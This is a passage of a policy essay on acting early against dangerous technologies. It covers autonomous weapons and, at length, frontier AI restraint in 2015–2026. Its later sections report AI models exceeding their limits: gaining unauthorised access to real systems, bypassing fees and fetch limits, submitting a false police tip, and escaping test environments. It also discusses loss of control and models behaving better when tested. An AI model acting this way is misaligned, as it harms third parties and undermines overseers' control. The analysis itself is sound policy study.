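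Løvold thinks the supporters should now negotiate outside the CCW, as campaigners did to get the landmine treaty of 1997. They could probably finish a treaty faster that way, and it might stigmatise the weapons even in countries that refused to sign. But Scharre and Lamberth quote Crootof's warning that a ban can hardly count as successful without the countries that make or use the weapon. Such a ban would also do little to reassure an army facing Russian or American autonomous weapons. The better argument for leaving the CCW is that its members may spend two more years drafting a treaty and then fail to adopt it.

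### What armies use now

In the same month of 2015, Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and Crootof wrote that armies were already using autonomous weapons. They defined the weapons differently. Human Rights Watch meant weapons that attack without "meaningful human control". Crootof meant any weapon that can select and attack a target independently, which includes automatic defences that have to react faster than a person can.

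The ICRC's 2026 advocacy paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality". In August, however, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General warned only that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting people autonomously, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places, but not yet widely.

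These statements are compatible if most autonomous weapons in use attack objects, such as incoming missiles, and only a few have attacked people. The evidence of autonomous attacks on people is thin, though. It comes largely from activists, and someone who finds the wreckage of a drone can't easily tell whether software or a pilot chose the target. Armies more commonly use AI to help a person find or follow a target. Such a weapon is only semi-autonomous, but it may need little more than a software change to attack without a person's approval.

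Armies have strong reasons to let drones choose their own targets. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but an autonomous drone does not need the link. One pilot can also control only a limited number of drones at once.

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, such as aerial drones and uncrewed boats, within 18 to 24 months, though not everything the Pentagon calls autonomous chooses its own targets. Scharre and Lamberth note that a new weapon is easier to ban before armies depend on it and before their officials have a reason to defend it. A programme like Replicator gives officials that reason, and the expert group is not due to finish until 2028.

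### Is it still early?

Early action can come before a technology exists, before anyone uses it, before it harms anyone, or before it does harm on a large scale. A ban in 2015 would have come before autonomous weapons existed by Human Rights Watch's definition, but by Crootof's definition they already existed and had been used.

A ban on all autonomous weapons would now come after years of use. It would hardly be preemptive for automatic missile defences, which armies already own, rely on and do not regard as a problem. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably still be preemptive in the weakest sense, because a few strikes may have happened but large-scale use has not. Y2K was at roughly this stage in the mid-1990s, when some systems had failed but most of the expected damage was still to come.

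That may soon change. If the CCW adopted a binding protocol at the end of 2028, and countries took as long to bring it into force as they did with Protocol IV, it would bind its first members in the second half of 2031, about eight years after the Pentagon announced Replicator.

### A ban on targeting people

The ICRC proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people, and limiting the targets, area, duration and scale of use of the rest. The prohibition on targeting people would restore some of the conditions that made the laser ban possible.

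| Feature of the laser case | All autonomous weapons | Only those that target people |
|---|---|---|
| Low military value | No: some do what no person can | Probably not: armies want to find and kill enemy soldiers |
| Clear line | No: people disagree about where autonomy begins | Mostly, although weapons aimed at vehicles also kill people |
| Little use so far | No | Probably |
| Similar devices that armies can keep | No | Yes: missile defences and weapons against vehicles |
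| Distinctive injury | No | No |
| Agreement of the big powers | No | No sign of it yet |

The main advantage of a ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people is that it would draw a clearer line. Scharre and Lamberth advise basing early bans on what a weapon is intended to do, because nobody can predict the technical details. Protocol IV did this when it banned lasers "specifically designed" to blind, and a ban on weapons designed to attack people could use similar wording.

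It would also have a similar loophole. An army could say that its drone targets trucks, although the drivers would die too, just as it could say that a laser targets optical equipment. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". That wording might close the loophole, depending on what "in practice" means, but it could also outlaw many weapons against vehicles, which armies would be much more reluctant to give up.

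Landmines are a more encouraging precedent than Crootof allows when she writes that autonomous weapons have no history of related regulation. An anti-personnel mine also kills without anyone deciding to kill that particular person, and most countries have already given such mines up. Scharre and Lamberth find that bans often build on earlier ones, and think the landmine treaty probably helped campaigners get cluster munitions banned in 2008. However, the precedent is least useful with the United States, Russia and China, the countries that matter most, because they resisted the ban on mines.

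The ICRC's limits on other autonomous weapons may be harder to keep. In the early twentieth century, countries tried to restrict which targets bombers and submarines could attack, but these rules collapsed in wartime. Complete bans have generally lasted better. If negotiators have time for only one part of the ICRC's proposal, the complete ban on targeting people is probably the better choice.

Even the narrower ban would be hard to check. Protocol IV has no inspections either, but an army that blinded thousands of soldiers would leave them all with the same unusual injury. A soldier killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone. Unless somebody leaked the software or the orders, an army could break the ban and say that a person had chosen every target.

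The hardest feature to restore is low military value, which Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth all consider very important. The Pentagon could give up its rifle-mounted laser because hardly anyone there wanted it. Drones that need no radio link to hunt soldiers would be much more useful, so the United States and Russia will probably resist even a narrow ban unless they come to fear the weapon more than they value it. That might happen if their enemies had cheap copies, but probably only after the weapons had killed many people.

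## Advanced AI, 2015–2026: do the conditions hold?

When Grace published her study of Asilomar in 2015, a small group of researchers already worried about more than autonomous weapons. They feared that the most capable AI systems, now called frontier models, might cause a catastrophe whatever their makers wanted them for. Researchers, governments and companies have since tried several times to restrain such systems early.

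### From principles to pauses

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre at Asilomar. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of the participants. One was that AI systems able to improve or copy themselves need strict safety and control measures. Thousands of people later signed the principles, but signing did not require anyone to change their work. Unlike the biologists, who had named two types of experiment and stopped doing them, the AI researchers did not name any experiments to stop, and no funder was prepared to turn their principles into rules.

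In March 2023 the same institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. No leading company announced a pause in response, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company less than four months after the letter. Most signatories were not training such systems, so they could not carry out the pause themselves, as the biologists who signed the 1974 letter could.

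The European Union passed the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. Legislators added most of its rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Developers of the largest models (by default, those whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations) must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month.

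Companies began to hold back in 2026, mostly after their own models had misbehaved. In August OpenAI paused its most advanced training because an unreleased model had escaped its isolated testing environment (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September it announced another pause, after its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It also postponed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

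On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord on "super intelligence", promising controls, outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. He said Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable.

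OpenAI had stopped because something went wrong. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted Anthropic's delay. That would make the delay the clearest example here of a company acting before something went wrong, but Anthropic had spent the summer investigating incidents of its own, so it was not acting on theory alone.

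### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, modeled the impact of Anthropic's steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic continued its other research, so the training that starts in January can presumably use what the researchers learned during the delay.

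The 14-day wait does more because it applies again to each new model. Amodei wants a law with a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also estimated the effect of both waits on the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Step | Lifland's estimate of the postponement | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
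|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 in Lifland's case) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two columns are not independent. In both, a wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock compare their result with Amodei's hope, in an earlier essay, that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year.

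Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters can both be right, because losing half of a three-month lead could badly hurt Anthropic's position while hardly changing when the world gets dangerous AI. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is more critical of the 14 days. Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and after reading the new one he changed the lower speed to 85.

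Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks people can build AI safely and make the risks "very small", and he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. Lifland doubts that anyone will know within a year or two how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. In July his group proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If Lifland is right about the science, a pause of a few months would be too short even if every company observed it.

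### The incidents of 2026

The historical cases suggested eight conditions that help people act early. The one that changed most for AI in 2026 was concrete evidence.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. All three happened during hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth, from January. Staff discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for an outside reviewer. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found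 nothing else as serious.

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident that is harder to blame on a configuration mistake. Its testers had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

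*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, describes four kinds of less serious action. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

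The October disclosure mainly changed how Anthropic tests its models. The company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It also notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Testing without live web access is safer but less realistic, because many customers will let the same models use the internet.

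### What small incidents can teach

Leaded petrol showed that an early failure helps only if it reveals how the larger harm would happen. The incidents of 2026 partly reveal this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. People who worry about losing control of AI have long feared a system that treats restrictions as obstacles to its goal. Claude did roughly this when it worked around a fee or a fetch limit.

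But for people to lose control of a model, it would also have to keep going after they tried to stop it, avoid detection, and get enough computers or money to make stopping it impractical. None of the incidents Anthropic described went nearly that far. The hacking cases are also ambiguous evidence about what a model would do knowingly, since Claude had been given a false account of where it was.

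The behaviour is also frequent enough, at 9 runs in 43 (21 percent), for engineers to reproduce it and see whether a change helps. If a model instead did something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, 43 tests would have a 99.6 percent chance of finding nothing, yet a million runs by customers would produce about a hundred cases. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave better during it. The engineers who turned their clocks forward before Y2K did not have this problem, because a payroll program could not detect that the date was false.

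Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, argue that nobody should count on incidents like these to bring the world to its senses. The two AI researchers, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to frontier development, give several reasons:

- Warnings may never be clear. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, and each slightly more competent escape attempt is old news by the time it happens.
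- A disaster obvious enough to alarm everyone would probably come from a fairly weak AI, so people may learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a disease, companies might say they needed better AI to defend against it.
- Even huge shocks often fail to produce sensible rules. Covid did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although many experts thought a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic.
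- Engineers can learn from a failure only if they understand the machine. After a fire killed three astronauts in Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable causes to a particular kind of wire near a leaky cooling line and to the pure oxygen in the cabin. When an AI misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

In August 2025 they described humanity's response to the warning signs up to then as, more or less, "a collective shrug". The response in 2026 was stronger. OpenAI stopped training, both companies published embarrassing details, and the White House brought the industry together. But their point about understanding still holds. Anthropic blamed the summer incidents on two model problems, both of which it had described in earlier documents about its models. Knowing about the problems had not been enough to fix them, and a phrase like "motivated reasoning"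 describes what a model does without identifying the underlying fault.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A system would have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so one that ignored its instructions would fail early, before it could do much harm. They therefore want governments to collect reports of incidents, protect whistleblowers and build resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause, for example by fixing software flaws and improving the detection of new diseases. They oppose confining AI to a few companies, partly because one company's mistake could then affect everyone.

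The incidents of 2026 support them in that the failures were small and people corrected some of the causes. But many happened inside companies and testing institutes, in some cases before the model's release, and slow and careful adoption by customers offers no protection at that stage.

The main crux is how fast AI advances. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin repeatedly improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting models will do things Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be beyond AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident. If another incident went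 undiscovered for that long at twice the historical rate, models would meanwhile advance by as much as they used to in about fourteen months.

AI Impacts asked whether people preparing for advanced AI would get plenty of feedback or have to succeed at the first attempt. So far they have had plenty, from models that people can still switch off. This feedback helps improve tests and security, but it cannot show that the same methods will work on a model that is much better at avoiding correction. Still, both camps would benefit from the same preparations. Yudkowsky and Soares think a warning helps only if people are ready to use it, and incident reporting is one way to be ready.

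### A danger that is hard to define

Berg's committee could describe in a few lines the experiments it wanted to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption as risks of AI. A rule that prevents one of these may do nothing about the others. In 2016, Parson expected this problem with AI.

People also disagree about what to limit. The 2023 letter covered systems more powerful than GPT-4 but gave no way to measure power. The EU counts the calculations used in training. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

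Amodei's waiting period is a fairly serious attempt at a narrow rule. It addresses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. He points out that this covers a wide range of activities. Companies have used AI for years to write data-filtering code, which worries hardly anyone. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, with no human understanding the result. Models cannot do this yet, and he thinks no company should let them.

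The wait avoids having to define exactly where the dangerous part begins, but it requires other definitions. Someone has to decide which models advance the frontier, and whether making a model more reliable counts as safety research or as a capability improvement, when it may be both. The negotiators in Vienna had similar trouble with the words "specifically designed", even though they were discussing a device with a single purpose.

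### Few companies, short leads and a lot of money

The condition that only a few people need to agree looks easy to meet at first. Only six companies signed the White House accord. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September Altman and his staff discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories. Competitors who agree to slow down might break antitrust law, but Congress could give them a narrow exemption, as it did for sharing information about Y2K.

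Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A congressional report found that American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted such models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). If only the American companies paused, others might therefore reach the same point in about a year, though they might also slow down without a leader to follow. This is why Lifland thinks a long slowdown needs China's agreement. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

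A small group also helps more when its members would suffer the losses themselves. AI developers would not escape a global catastrophe, but most of the victims would have had no say in the decision and no share of the profits. In that respect AI resembles leaded petrol more than Y2K. Lawsuits could make companies bear more of the loss, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that new rules should not weaken existing liability. Both think liability alone is not enough. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage it from risking a disaster that would cost ten times as much.

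Money is the biggest difference from the earlier cases. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026. Some of this is unrelated to AI, and some is for leases that run for 30 years. Even so, the total is about thirty times the US Commerce Department's estimate of what the whole country spent on Y2K, before adjusting for inflation. Companies spent the Y2K money to prevent a harm, but they are now spending on a technology that might cause one, which gives them a strong reason to resist rules that would leave their data centres idle.

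But a narrow restriction would not do that. If training more powerful models were limited, data centres could still run existing ones and would keep much of their value, just as armies kept their laser rangefinders under the ban on blinding lasers. Small steps may cost even less. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei's announcement. This is weak evidence, because the price had dipped below its initial offering level the week before and may have been recovering anyway.

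A longer pause would do more than financial harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is even partly right, a pause of several years would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented, and any calculation should count them against the pause. The benefit depends on how much of the risk the pause removes. A delay that postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days probably removes almost none, unless the company uses the time very well, so it can be a poor precaution even if it is inexpensive.

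### Insiders who warn and keep building

Grace found in 2015 that leading AI researchers rarely led the work on safety. This has changed more than almost anything else on the list. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and security have improved a lot. Mowshowitz adds that there are many sceptics, so prominent experts are alarmed but there is no consensus.

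Berg dropped his experiment when he could not convince himself it was safe, but the heads of the AI companies have mostly continued developing AI. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus that also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

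Amodei defends this as a "race to the top". He says that when a recruit tells a rival that they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, the rival soon takes an interest in that practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but points out that a company at the front also draws others into the race to build superintelligence. If its safety standards are too low, copying them does not help enough. Both effects seem real, and it is hard to say which is larger.

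The double role also makes the warnings easier to dismiss. Amodei complains that critics accuse him of hype and of seeking rules that suit his own company. Employees may have less to gain from exaggerating, but their employers can ignore them. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

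### Who could make them stop

The NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for the research. Investors and customers pay for frontier AI, and so far they have not made restraint a condition. The White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contains only a vague reference to future laws, so it is weaker than the NIH guidelines.

The EU has more leverage. A company with $50 billion of turnover could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, and losing access to the European market would probably hurt more. But the Commission has barely begun to use these powers. Some lawyers also argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers companies' internal testing, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the law may not apply to the testing during which some of the most worrying incidents happened.

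Auditors did a lot to get companies to prepare for Y2K, and they had influence because they could withhold approval of a company's accounts. Embedded evaluators might play a similar part in AI. They are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, and they check whether a company's safety practices work as it claims. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei wants the law to require them. Evaluators would need leverage comparable to the auditors'. Amodei proposes letting the government block both the release and the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, which could give a bad report real consequences.

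Public opinion favours restraint, at least in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities in both parties, while 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) includes another poll, in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

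Politicians may still see little reward in acting. Large majorities also want more spending on disaster prevention, yet Healy and Malhotra found that presidents gained no votes from that spending. The incidents may help by giving people a specific event to ask their representatives about. According to Lotz, calls for new restrictions were building in Washington by the end of November.

### No date, and rules that start loose

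AI has no fixed deadline like Y2K's 1 January 2000, only forecasts. Lifland and colleagues now think an AI system better than a team of the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Before METR's estimate, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a finance director is unlikely to treat a date that moves this much as a deadline. The owners of encrypted systems have much the same difficulty.

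However, another model is always on the way, so there is always an imminent product. That gives people something definite to object to, and it helped OpenAI's researchers get GPT-6.1 Astra held back. It is less useful for writing laws, because models change faster than laws can be made. The EU took more than five years to get from a proposal to full enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier models could barely write one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI companies.

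Revisable rules would suit advanced AI, and nearly all the current proposals allow for revision, but most would start loose and tighten later. Amodei calls the 14-day wait "a first small step", and he wants an agency to have discretion to lengthen the legal wait substantially. The scientists at Asilomar started with strict rules and loosened them later, so they had a reason to want more safety tests. A company under a short wait has no such reason, because new evidence could only make the wait longer. The makers of leaded petrol were in a similar position after 1926.

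Anthropic's pause in general releases is better designed in this respect. It ends when the filters against misuse improve, so the company has to make progress on safety before it can sell the product. The weakness is that Anthropic both set the standard and decides when it has met it.

### Which AI risks resemble the three cases

It is hard to say whether the conditions hold for "AI" as a whole, in large part because they hold much better for some of its risks than for others.

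| | Specific dangerous capability | Loss of control | Gradual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon | A model evades attempts to correct or stop it | People hand over more and more decisions to AI |
| Can people test for it early? | Largely | Only the first steps | Hardly |
| Is there a moment of onset? | Yes, roughly when a model passes the test | Perhaps, but people may notice too late | No |
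| Nearest past case | Blinding lasers | Recombinant DNA | Leaded petrol |

A specific dangerous capability is the most promising target for early action. Developers can test for it before release, then hold the model back or add filters, and customers lose little if a chatbot refuses to help with weapons. An agreement could cover that capability without restricting the rest of AI. The agreement would be much harder to apply to open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

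Loss of control over AI resembles what the biologists feared in 1974, because experts disagree about whether the catastrophe is possible and an escape might be irreversible. But the biologists could test their fear on mice, and they had weakened strains as a second barrier. AI developers can test models in sandboxes, though some models have already got out of them. No one can be confident that a test result will still apply to next year's model, whereas the laboratory strain of *E. coli* changed little from year to year.

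Gradual harms fit the pattern of the three cases least well. Lotz mentions reports that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems safely instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. But authority could pass to AI without anyone deciding to hand it over. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for signs of Claude's own misbehaviour. At a minute each, reading them would have taken one person about 85 years of full-time work. The decision was sensible, and most others like it probably were too, but together they could leave people unable to check what AI systems are doing.

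A gradual harm has no natural starting point, so people would have to choose one in advance. A government could decide now, for example, that companies must slow down if AI makes research progress three times as fast as it used to be. Somebody would then have to measure the speedup. METR estimated Anthropic's at about two times, with a range of 1.3 to 3, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the same company had reached the limit.
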